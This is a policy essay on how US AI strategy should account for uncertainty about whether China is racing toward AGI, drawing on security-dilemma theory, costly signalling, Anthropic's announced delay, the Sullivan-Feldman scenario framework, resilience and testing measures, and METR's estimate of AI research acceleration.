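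American leaders had other reasons to continue by then. They were still fighting Japan, and Roosevelt and Churchill had discussed using the bomb against it two months before Alsos reached Strasbourg. Some officials were also thinking about the Soviet Union. Continuing may have been right for those reasons, but the German threat had justified starting the work, and its disappearance did not lead to a formal review of whether to continue.

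The same could easily happen to an American programme that began as preparation in case China was racing. By the time analysts concluded that it was not, companies would have contracts, states would have jobs to protect, and officials would have found new uses for the computers. To guard against this, the government could set a trigger for standing down as well as an expiry date. In the running example, it would let the preparations lapse if the estimated chance of Chinese acceleration fell back below 27%. Anyone who wanted to keep them for another purpose would have to propose that separately.

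## How American racing or restraint changes China's choice

Chinese analysts look for signposts too. If the US government secures extra sites and electricity and gets companies to agree to pool their chips, those analysts will see much the same signs that Americans would take as evidence that China is racing. They may then advise China's leaders to prepare, or to race.

The probability q that China accelerates depends partly on which policy the United States chooses. An American hedge against a Chinese race might make that race more likely. American restraint might reassure China, or it might tempt China to pull ahead. The methods described so far leave out these effects because they treat China's conduct as something to forecast and prepare for, not something US policy can influence.

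### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz coined the term "security dilemma" for an old problem. A state that arms to protect itself makes its neighbours feel less safe, so they arm too, and all of them can end up worse off even if none wanted to attack. Robert Jervis argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) that the problem's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending, and on whether preparations for defence look different from preparations for attack. Building a fortress alarms few people because it can't be used to invade, but tanks bought to defend a border can also cross it.

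Jervis thought the most dangerous situation was one in which attack has the advantage and nobody can tell preparation for attack from preparation for defence. AI may be such a case, since outsiders can seldom tell what a data centre is for. If being first brings a large advantage, neither country can safely wait to find out what the other intends. Misjudging the other's intentions matters less if the advantage is small, even though the data centres are just as hard to interpret.

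In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), Jervis described two opposite ways a rivalry can go wrong. In the spiral model, both sides want only security, but each takes the other's preparations as hostile. Threats make matters worse and reassurance helps. The usual example is the First World War. In the deterrence model, one side wants to expand and takes concessions as a sign of weakness, as Hitler did in the 1930s, so firmness keeps the peace. Which model applies depends mostly on what the rival wants, so officials who are unsure of China's intent are also unsure whether firmness will deter China or provoke it.

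Leaders caught in a spiral find it hard to recognise. Jervis observed that leaders who know their own preparations are defensive tend to assume that the rival knows this too. When the rival reacts with hostility, they conclude that the rival was aggressive all along. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes a similar pattern in AI, in which the United States and China each see the other as the problem.

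### The running example with a China that reacts

Suppose the United States is sure that China is at least at the baseline pace and puts q at 0.3. If q stays the same whatever America does, the hedge is the best policy by a small margin. Now suppose China can see what America does, a visible hedge raises q to 0.35, and racing raises it to 0.8. These figures are illustrative.

| | Average payoff if q stays at 0.3 | q after China reacts | Average payoff after China reacts |
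|---|---|---|---|
| US baseline | 60.4 | 0.3 | **60.4** |
| US hedge | **60.7** | 0.35 | 59.65 |
| US accelerated | 58.4 | 0.8 | 52.4 |

The baseline is now best, because the hedge's lead was so small that it would disappear if the preparations raised q by more than about 1.4 percentage points. The hedge can withstand a larger increase in q when a Chinese race is already likely. If q starts at 0.5, the hedge stays ahead of the baseline unless it raises q by about 12 points.

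The case for racing weakens more. If racing itself raises q to 80%, racing beats the baseline only when q would otherwise have been above 55%, rather than above 40%.

Racing would still look like the right decision afterwards, even where it had caused China to accelerate. If America raced in 100 such situations, China would accelerate in 80. In 50 of those 80, China would have stayed at baseline if America had not raced. In all 80, though, America would have 50 points instead of the 38 it would have got by facing a racing China at the baseline pace, so officials could say that events had proved them right about China.

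Provoking China does the most damage if China was not pursuing AGI at all. In that case, the United States would have received 100 points by staying at baseline, but it gets 50 if it races and China responds by accelerating.

China's payoffs help explain why an American hedge could provoke a race. If China also puts the danger, c, at 20, it should race when it thinks the chance of American acceleration is above 40%. Suppose Chinese analysts put that chance at 35%, and American preparations lead them to raise it to 45%. China's best choice then changes from restraint to racing, although neither country wanted a race.

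The same preparations could restrain a China that is less worried about the danger. If China puts c at 10, it gets 70 points when both countries stay at baseline and 72 by accelerating alone, so it accelerates if it expects America never to respond. But if America follows eight months later and recovers two thirds of what it would have lost, accelerating brings China only 64, so China does better to stay at baseline. If the hedge lowered q from 0.3 to 0.2 in this way, the hedge's average payoff would rise to 62.8.

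A secret hedge would avoid provoking China while it stayed secret, but it would deter nobody and would look like a hidden race if China discovered it. The government could instead choose preparations that let it respond faster without resembling a race, such as settling who has the authority to act and building grid connections that ordinary customers can use in the meantime.

### Whether American policy has moved Beijing

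Beijing has had plenty of American statements to react to. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project" for AGI. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites this recommendation as part of a growing demand for government involvement. According to Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025), President Trump said at an event in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and was going to win it. Slashdot's *Eric Schmidt Argues Against a 'Manhattan Project for AGI'* reports that Schmidt, a former head of Google, and two co-authors warned that an American bid for exclusive control of superintelligence could provoke fierce Chinese retaliation, perhaps a cyberattack.

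It is much harder to show that Beijing changed course as a result. The State Council issued its AI+ plan a month after Trump's speech, but Premier Li Qiang had announced the AI+ initiative in March 2024. Three days after the speech, Li proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. This suggests the speech had not provoked China's leaders into racing, though a country that is behind has its own reasons to favour cooperation. China's national AI plan and the Beijing institute for AGI both predate ChatGPT and the broad American chip controls of October 2022.

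American pressure has probably changed how China builds AI more than what China wants it for. Treasury Secretary Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy because it was trying to build its own supply (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes a "self-serving" argument among Chinese technologists and officials that large language models are not the best route to advanced AI. The Council leaves open whether China follows its different strategy by choice or necessity.

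Rivals in earlier arms races often acted for domestic reasons. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of the Soviet Union in 1979, "When we build, they build; when we cut, they build." If China behaves like that, q will hardly change whatever America does, and the first column of the table applies.

The United States has never slowed its AI development to see what China would do, so the most confident claims on either side are untested predictions. In September 2026 Bessent said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," as quoted by the Center for American Progress. The technology executive Alvin Wang Graylin called that belief "complete BS" in an interview in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*.

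The evidence gives little support for the idea that American talk created China's interest in AGI. But Beijing's mild reaction to speeches does not show how it would respond to a real American race, because a government crash programme would be far more alarming than a speech.

### Signals that a racing country would not send

A government that wants mutual restraint has to convince a suspicious rival that it will not cheat. A promise does not help much, because a cheater would make the same one. In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (2000), the political scientist Andrew Kydd proposes a costly signal, an action large enough that a cheater would not take it but small enough that an honest state would risk it despite doubts about its rival.

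The running example shows how large that is. Suppose Beijing thinks Washington either puts c at 20 and will stay at baseline if China does, or puts c at 10 and will race regardless of what China does. For the cautious government, convincing China to stay at baseline is worth 20 points, because it gets 70 from mutual caution instead of 50 from a mutual race. For the government that intends to race, it is worth only 12, the difference between racing alone and racing against a rival. Only the cautious government would take an action that lowered its own payoff by between 12 and 20 points to convince China, so China could tell which government it faced by whether Washington took it.

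In general, the signal has to reduce the sender's payoff by more than G and less than the cautious government's c. If that government's c is below G, no signal of this kind can work. When one can work, it still uses up more than half of what the cautious government stood to gain. A better signal hurts a cheater much more than an honest state. Admitting inspectors is an example, since a country that is not racing has less to hide, although it would still worry about spying.

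Kydd's main historical case is the end of the Cold War. Under a 1987 treaty, Mikhail Gorbachev accepted inspections and destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States did. He withdrew the Soviet army from Afghanistan, and in December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops without asking for anything in return. A Soviet leader who planned to invade Western Europe was unlikely to give up the forces he needed to do it, so Western leaders who had discounted Gorbachev's speeches came to trust him as these actions accumulated.

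Gorbachev's most convincing steps were also hard to reverse, which is a problem for an American government that wants to keep its options open. If it can cancel a measure quickly, it loses little when China cheats, but China also learns little from the measure.

### Proposals for restraint

American restraint is most likely to work when China can see and match it, and when America can withdraw it if China takes advantage. The proposals for restraint made in 2026 differ a good deal on these points.

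Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise formally not to attack each other's AI projects, as an alternative to preventive sabotage, which he thinks would leave each side watching the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia". He concedes that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem, so he treats them as a base for further steps. America would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, keep investing enough not to fall decisively behind, and above all become more resilient, with dispersed data centres, backup systems and better cyber defences. In Jervis's terms, resilience gives defence the advantage, so one country can become safer without threatening the other.

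Mazarr's plan has two weaknesses as a way to reassure China. He suggests hiding parts of the American AI system to protect them from attack, but the hidden parts cannot reassure China. He also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, so that no single advance lets one country dominate. If he is wrong, the promises would be hardest to keep when they mattered most.

RAND's AGI Rideout strategy aims to ensure that the United States survives the arrival of AGI however it happens, partly by preparing to counter AI-enabled weapons. Frelinger and Mueller state that it does not aim to win the race or to restrict the pace of progress. The strategy weakens one motive for racing, the fear that coming second means ruin. But China might find preparations to counter AI-enabled weapons hard to distinguish from preparations to attack.

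Another RAND idea is to plan now for cooperation that may become possible later. Society Speaks' *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) summarises its premise, that the United States benefits from preserving the option of future engagement with China. Such plans cost little and commit nobody, but they are an option in the sense used earlier only if the agencies could carry them out.

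#### Anthropic's delay

The clearest proposal by an American developer to slow down came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, proposed that companies slow the improvement of AI so that safety work could keep up (Amodei, 2026). Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with help from governments. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to check compliance.

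On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. As an experiment, the company will also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to improve later ones. Amodei still rejects a pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). He wants to coordinate with China but keep the export controls. Beijing could reasonably read this as an offer to slow down on terms that preserve the American lead.

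The effect on the pace of AI is small. The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is partly because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues in the meantime. The waiting period has a larger effect, probably because it recurs with each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Researchers would keep using the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through fog near the Grand Canyon.

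The delay is also a weak signal because it sacrifices so little. In the earlier illustration, the US lost half a point for each month of delay, so a six-week delay by the whole country would lose about 0.7 points. It would have to lose 12 to show that its government did not intend to race. The country loses even less when only one company delays. The delay may not have cost the company much either, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, according to Michael Parekh's newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had already pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow.

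A small effect on China's choice can still justify a signal that loses America little. Staying at baseline is worth 32 points more to America when China is at baseline than when it accelerates, so a nationwide delay that lost America 0.7 points would make up for that loss if it lowered q by just over two percentage points.

#### The Shenzhen statements

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), Trump said afterwards that they had agreed it would be good to have at least minimum guardrails on AI but had not discussed what the minimum was. The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention an agreement on guardrails. It reports Xi's view that the two countries should coordinate against AI's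 safety risks and ensure it always remains under human control.

The next day Bessent described a more specific understanding, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither government had explained how this would work. The understanding would extend one that Xi and President Biden reached in 2024, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. It would limit how the two militaries use AI, but not how fast either country develops it.

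The American position has also shifted often. Before the leaders' September summit in Washington, Trump said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The summit still produced an agreement to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold talks on AI in November (Wu, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, 2026, which covers both governments' statements). Within days, Trump said that working with Xi on governing AI would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*). In Shenzhen, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for safety cooperation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026).

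Chinese planners have little reason to base policy on statements that change this quickly. The incident channel is more promising because officials can use it regardless of what their leaders last said. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that support from the top produces "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies can test models, define thresholds and follow through.

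The ratings in this table are judgments.

| Measure | Can America withdraw it? | Can China see it? | Can China match it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise not to attack AI projects (Mazarr) | Yes, at once | The promise, but not secret plans to break it | Yes, with the same promise |
| Resilience (Mazarr; Frelinger and Mueller) | Slowly, and with little reason to | In part, unless America hides it | Yes, without any agreement |
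| Plans for later cooperation | Yes | Only if America shares them | Yes |
| Anthropic's delay | Yes, and it may end in January | The announcement, but not the training itself | Yes, but outsiders could not easily check |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | Yes | Hardly, since it concerns secret systems | In words, but neither side can check |

Most of these measures are easy to withdraw, which makes them fairly safe for America but not very convincing to China. Resilience measures are harder to withdraw, but they are useful even if China ignores them.

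### Secret racing and weak verification

The best argument against American restraint is that China could agree to it in public and race in secret. American companies that announce a delay answer to shareholders and reporters, but a Chinese laboratory could announce the same delay and ignore it. Secret racing would be hard to detect because satellite photographs don't show better algorithms and Chinese companies can rent chips abroad. The Soviet Union cheated on the Biological Weapons Convention, which had no inspections. If China raced in secret and the United States noticed too late, the United States would get 38 points in the running example instead of the 50 it could have had by racing.

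Verification does not have to be perfect to prevent this, however. Suppose China puts c at 10, so that it gains 2 points by accelerating secretly while America stays at baseline. If America finds out at once and accelerates too, China ends up 10 points worse off than if it had not cheated. Cheating then pays only if the chance of being caught is below one in six. In general, the chance of detection has to be at least

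1 − c/G,

where c is the danger as China sees it. If America took eight months to respond, as in the hedge, the necessary chance would rise from one in six to one in four. With a first-mover advantage of 100 instead of 60, and an immediate response, it would be one in two. If China thought the danger was only 2 points and the advantage was 60, it would be five in six. Weak verification may therefore be enough if Chinese leaders take the danger seriously, and is nearly useless if they do not and the prize is large.

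The Soviet case also shows that real restraint may not convince a rival who cannot see it. Ken Alibek, a senior official in the Soviet programme, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed the American renunciation was a trick. He changed his mind only after touring former American weapons sites in December 1991, 22 years after Nixon had ended the American programme. Inspections would let America and China check on each other.

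Governments could start with what is easiest to count, such as the chips in large data centres, and work together on ways to verify the rest. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) examines whether joint research would advance dangerous capabilities, leak sensitive information or give a rival chances to do harm. It finds that verification methods and shared protocols may be suitable for such research. Amodei's embedded evaluators are another possible model, since bank supervisors already work inside the institutions they oversee. But Beijing would have little reason to trust evaluators chosen by Americans, and it has not agreed to let evaluators of its own into Chinese laboratories.

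The AI Futures Project would go much further than Amodei. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that America should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing. Such a pause would be a costly signal in Kydd's sense, because it would use up part of the American lead. By Lifland's account, that lead is far shorter than the many years of slowdown that safety requires, so America could wait only a limited time for China's answer.

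## Which measures hold up whether or not China is racing

American officials can take some measures before they decide how fast to develop AI, such as protecting the power grid from hackers, which would help regardless of what China is trying to build. An emergency programme to build AGI would help only if China were racing, and might not help even then. To sort measures in this way, officials need a set of possible futures that differ only in China's conduct.

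The *Foreign Affairs* article *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described a set of measures that hold up whether or not China is racing. Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who has built AI systems for the US government, wrote the article.

### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman ask three questions, each with two possible answers, which gives eight possible worlds. The first is whether AI will reach superintelligence or remain "bounded and jagged", meaning that progress stalls for a long time and leaves systems that excel at some tasks, such as coding, but struggle with others, such as judgment. The second is whether rivals can copy breakthroughs easily, for instance by theft or distillation, or will find catching up slow and expensive because they lack the chips, expertise and data. The third is whether China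 is racing to the frontier or putting its resources into using AI widely and imitating American advances later.

Officials first choose a base case, the world they think most likely, and check whether each proposal makes sense there. They then turn to the worlds where the United States has the most to lose, chiefly World One, in which superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing. They ask what would prevent or soften the worst outcomes there, even if they think those worlds unlikely. Finally, they hedge by adjusting a policy that suits the base case until it also holds up in the most dangerous worlds. Sullivan and Feldman want the government to keep a plan ready for each of the eight worlds, and intelligence agencies to watch for changes along each axis and update the odds.

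Sullivan and Feldman's method differs from robust decision making (RDM) mainly in starting from a base case. An official who thinks China is racing and one who doubts it will start from different worlds, and may argue about which is likelier without ever comparing policies. RDM starts from a policy, and analysts then search hundreds or thousands of computed futures for the important scenarios. Sullivan and Feldman choose their eight scenarios in advance and describe the results in words.

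Sullivan and Feldman's framework also has no axis for the danger that hurrying adds, which is c in the running example. In the 27 futures, c helped determine where racing failed, so leaving it out can make racing look safer than it is. They suggest distinguishing beneficial from dangerous superintelligence later, if it becomes clear that superintelligence is within reach, but by then the government may already have chosen its pace.

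### Changing only China's conduct

Officials can avoid arguing about whether China is racing by comparing pairs of worlds that differ only on that point: One and Two, Three and Four, Five and Six, and Seven and Eight. The table summarises what Sullivan and Feldman recommend in each world.

| Worlds | If China is racing (odd numbers) | If it is not (even numbers) | In both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: superintelligence, hard to catch up | Consider an emergency national project; explore mutual restraint | Develop at a measured pace; slow down alone if safety work needs time | High research spending; protection of models and data centres |
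| 3 and 4: superintelligence, easy to catch up | Race defensively, adding protection with each advance | Holding back is more attractive, but risky | Stronger defences; safeguards against loss of control |
| 5 and 6: bounded AI, hard to catch up | Long-term industrial policy; spread American systems abroad quickly | Concentrate on safety and shared prosperity; spread systems selectively | Wide use of AI at home; protection of the most important technology |
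| 7 and 8: bounded AI, easy to catch up | Innovate at least as fast as China; put public money behind exports | Let expected revenue guide investment | Make American and allied systems the usual choice abroad |

China's conduct mainly affects how hard the United States should push frontier AI development. It matters most between Worlds One and Two, because the United States should consider an emergency project in the first but is free to slow down in the second. It matters least between Worlds Seven and Eight, because competing for foreign customers is the top priority in both.

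Some of the advice depends more on whether breakthroughs are easy to copy than on whether China is racing. Secrecy and chip export controls are very valuable in World One and much less so in World Seven, although China is racing in both. Even if officials knew China's intent, they would therefore still not know how much to spend on keeping secrets.

### A China that starts late or in secret

The United States could move from an even-numbered world to an odd-numbered one at short notice, or be in an odd-numbered one without knowing it. Sullivan and Feldman warn that if the United States reached superintelligence in World Two, China would probably "flip into racing mode overnight", and that in World Four, China could race in secret.

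A late start would seriously handicap China in World Two, because its leaders could decide to race overnight but could not build the chips and expertise that quickly. The handicap would be much smaller in World Four, where copying is easy. A sudden decision to race is therefore most dangerous where copying is easy, which is also where Sullivan and Feldman find the case for holding back somewhat stronger.

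Lead time therefore matters in sorting the measures. The government has to start a measure that takes three years before it knows whether China will race, but it can wait for a warning sign before starting one that takes three months. It should start slow measures now if they do little harm if China never races. It should plan harmful ones but not carry them out until there is evidence to justify them.

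### An emergency national AGI project

In World One, Sullivan and Feldman think the United States might have to consider a new Manhattan Project. The government would commit public money, coordinate the companies closely and impose military secrecy. It might use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president broad authority over industry for national defence. It would also have to choose between one central organisation, which is easier to guard, and several competing laboratories, which might succeed sooner.

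They do not recommend such a project in any of the other seven worlds. In World Two, the United States would probably not need one. In World Three, a single national champion would do little for security because rivals would soon copy whatever it built. If AI is bounded, emergency research spending is unnecessary even if China is racing.

The running example gives a rough idea of how confident officials should be before they start. Treat the project as racing with public money, keep c at 20, and let G be 18 if catching up is hard and 6 if it is easy. Racing is then worthwhile only if the chance that China is racing exceeds:

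| What "not racing" means | Hard to catch up | Easy to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| China is at baseline | 10% | 70% |
| China is not pursuing AGI | 53% | 77% |

When catching up is hard, the difference between the two rows moves the threshold from 10% to 53%. We miss that difference if we ask only whether China is racing. World Two fits the second row better, because Sullivan and Feldman describe an America that is almost certain to be alone at the frontier.

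These thresholds leave out the public money and disruption the project would involve. If those amounted to a further 5 points, the 10% threshold would rise to 35% and the 53% threshold to 66%. With easy copying, officials would need to be at least 95% sure that China was racing. The thresholds also leave out the chance that the project would provoke China, which would raise them further.

Like the Manhattan Project, an emergency project would also be hard to stop. The strongest case is for preparing one without starting it. Officials could draft the legal orders, decide who would be in charge and agree on how companies would share their chips. This work would take months of staff time, and it would alarm Beijing far less than new data centres would. It would also provide the ready plan that Sullivan and Feldman want for World One.

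### Sorting the other measures

A measure is no-regret compared with doing nothing if it is worth more than it costs in every world. It is low-regret if the loss never exceeds a stated margin, which can again be 5 points. For example, a cyber-defence programme that costs 2 points and is worth 8 in World One and 3 in World Eight, where its value is lowest, is no-regret. If it were worth only 1 in World Eight, it would lose a point there and be low-regret.

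Whether a measure is no-regret also depends on its size. If the government doubled the cost of the first programme from 2 points to 4, and its benefit in World Eight rose only from 3 points to 3.5, the larger programme would lose half a point there.

The next two tables rate the main measures. The ratings are judgments, because Sullivan and Feldman do not estimate costs or lead times. The first table shows where each measure helps.

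| Measure | Worlds 1 and 2 | Worlds 3 and 4 | Worlds 5 and 6 | Worlds 7 and 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency AGI project | Only in 1 | Doubtful in 3, harmful in 4 | Neither | Neither |
| Computing power and energy | Both | Both | Both | Both, mostly for running models |
| Protecting model weights | Both | Both, if theft is what makes copying easy | Both | Little in either |
| Cyber and biological resilience | Both | Both, most in 3 | Both | Both |
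| Testing capacity | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Adoption at home | Both | Both | Both, more urgent in 5 | Both |
| Spread abroad | Both, mainly to allies | Both | Widely in 5, selectively in 6 | Both |

The second table divides some of these measures, because one part may be no-regret while another is not.

| Measure | Main cost | Can the government reverse it? | Lead time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
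| Emergency AGI project | Added danger; public money; Chinese reaction | In law, but rarely in practice | Months for the orders, years for new sites | Prepare only |
| Electricity supply | Money; higher bills if demand disappoints | No, but other customers can use it | Years | Low-regret |
| Chips | Money; rapid loss of value | By resale, at a loss | Months to years | Leave mostly to companies |
| Protecting model weights | Slower research; narrower hiring | Yes | Months for basic steps, years against foreign spies | Low-regret |
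| Ordinary cyber and disease defences | Money | Yes | Months to years | No-regret |
| Fallbacks for AI failures | Upkeep; lower efficiency | Yes | Months to years | Low-regret |
| Modest testing capacity | Salaries; scarce experts | Yes | About a year | No-regret |
| Adoption at home | Accidents; lost jobs | Slowly | Years | Low-regret with fallbacks |
| Spread abroad | Subsidies; leaks | Access yes, published weights no | Years | Low-regret for access |

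### Resilience

Jackson treats building AGI as a sprint, which is followed by a marathon. During the marathon, countries gain the benefits of AI each year, minus the damage from accidents, misuse and social disruption. In an invented example, the country that finished second in the sprint loses 5% less to such damage and eventually overtakes the winner.

How soon that happens depends on how much damage accidents do. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and the winner starts three years earlier. If the damage is 90 a year, the winner keeps 10 a year and the more resilient runner-up keeps 14.5, so the runner-up's total overtakes the winner's a little under ten years after the winner started. If the damage is only 20 a year, they keep 80 and 81, and the runner-up needs 243 years to overtake. Resilience can let the runner-up overtake in a reasonable time only if accidents cancel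 most of the benefits of AI.

Jackson also counts the runner-up's losses only from when it gets the technology. But he expects serious accidents to spread across borders, so the runner-up would probably suffer from the winner's AI before it had any benefits of its own. He deliberately leaves out futures in which the first country gains lasting dominance. In the most extreme version of World One, resilience might not save the loser.

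In less extreme futures, resilience helps America no matter which country builds AGI first. If China races and gets there first, a resilient America can withstand the damage and catch up. If China is not racing, America will probably be first and will have the most to fear from its own systems.

Some of this work would be worth doing even in World Eight. Jackson points out that better biosecurity would help against natural diseases whether or not AI ever helps anyone make a weapon. Defenses that keep AI-assisted hackers out of a water company's systems also keep out ordinary hackers. These are true no-regret measures, but the government or the companies must fund them now.

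Other measures are worthwhile only if AI accidents become common. Jackson wants infrastructure companies to keep manual controls and alternative communications working, and data centres to be able to shut down one misbehaving system without cutting off their other customers. He acknowledges that such fallbacks can be expensive to maintain and less efficient to run. They are low-regret, but they mean paying to maintain equipment that may never be needed.

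Companies are unlikely to do enough of this on their own, because a failure at a less careful company can still reach them through shared networks. After the September 11 attacks, researchers worried that this weakest-link problem would discourage firms from protecting themselves, and Jackson expects the same with AI. The government may therefore have to coordinate or subsidise the work. Most of these defences do have the advantage of not requiring anyone to establish who caused an incident, let alone what China intended.

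### Testing and the White House accord

Testing capacity means the staff, computers and access a government needs to find out what a new model can do. It costs little compared with a data centre, and it would be useful in all eight worlds because each contains models that could help a hacker or fail in a hospital.

Tests can also help the United States choose its pace. Suppose China is at baseline, G is 18, and c is equally likely to be 10 or 30. Racing loses 2 points on average, so without more information the United States should stay at baseline. If tests revealed c in advance, the United States could race only when c was 10. It would then gain 8 points half the time, so the tests would be worth 4 points on average. Under RAND's payoffs, the tests would not change the American pace against a racing China, but they would still show which models were too dangerous to release.

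Six American companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) have promised some of this work in the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" here refers to AI in general. The accord calls for safety controls, audits, internal monitoring and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) and other reports.

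In December the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on dates. By 31 December, each company is to form a team to monitor the safety of its models, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. The controls are meant partly to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies will aim to have independent board committees review compliance by then. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*.

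These commitments impose little burden and make sense whatever China is doing. Their weakness is that the companies hire the auditors and keep their own standards. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Unless the findings reach the government, officials will know little more about the danger than before. Setting a completion date for the audits and giving government testers a right to see the results would add little burden and give China no advantage.

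### Model weights, electricity and the spread of AI

Protecting model weights matters most when theft is the quickest way to catch up. Because theft is one of the things that make catching up easy, preventing it also influences which world the United States is in. Protecting weights does less against distillation, and nothing against a rival that makes the same discovery independently. In World Two, Sullivan and Feldman would also stop China from buying the intellectual property of failed American AI companies.

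The advice for World Seven is almost the opposite: publish or widely license safe versions of important systems so that foreign customers do not turn to Chinese ones. Because publication cannot be undone and nobody knows how easy copying will be, it is safer for now to guard the newest models and release older or less dangerous ones. Guarding them slows research, because staff have to work under tighter rules and companies may have to turn away some good applicants.

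The United States needs computing power in every scenario, to train models in some and to run them in others. But chips lose much of their value within a few years, and American companies are already buying them with their own money. Power lines and generating plants last for decades and can serve homes and factories if AI is less useful than expected. The government can also do more to expand the supply of electricity than of chips, because public agencies issue many of the permits and a long-distance transmission line often takes about ten years to plan and build. Cheap power would also give companies less reason to move their largest training runs overseas, which Sullivan and Feldman say some companies would prefer to do. If demand falls short, households may have to pay for unused lines unless data-centre owners have agreed to cover them.

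Adopting AI at home matters most if its capabilities are bounded, because the advantage then goes to the country that uses it best. But each new use creates another way for AI to fail. A hospital that has dismissed the staff who could work without AI cannot quickly go back, so adoption is low-regret only if fallbacks grow with it. Adoption will also put people out of work. Jackson thinks neglecting displaced workers could lead to unrest or violence, and recommends treating help for them as part of the national competition.

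The spread of American AI abroad could matter more if China is not racing. In that case, Sullivan and Feldman expect China to copy American breakthroughs, sell cheap versions around the world and build them into robots. The United States could respond by subsidising American companies to sell access to models in data centres that they or allied firms control. This would be low-regret because the provider could cut off a customer who misused the model. The cost is the subsidy, some of which would go to sales that companies would have made anyway.

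### AI that speeds up AI research

Since Sullivan and Feldman published their framework in January 2026, new evidence has appeared on whether AI will reach superintelligence. METR, an independent AI evaluator, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

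METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The estimate is uncertain, since other reasonable analyses of the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

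OpenAI's results from the same month vary more by task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of the checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the complex coding needed to run models for users. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) had announced that the company had an automated "research intern" and was making strong progress towards an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It cautioned that overall progress would probably be slower than its measures of agents' work suggested.

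OpenAI's figures show that AI is still jagged, meaning better at some tasks than others, but not that its capabilities are bounded. METR's estimate is evidence against an early plateau, although progress can speed up for a while and then stall. Together, the figures and the estimate make Worlds One to Four more likely than they seemed in January.

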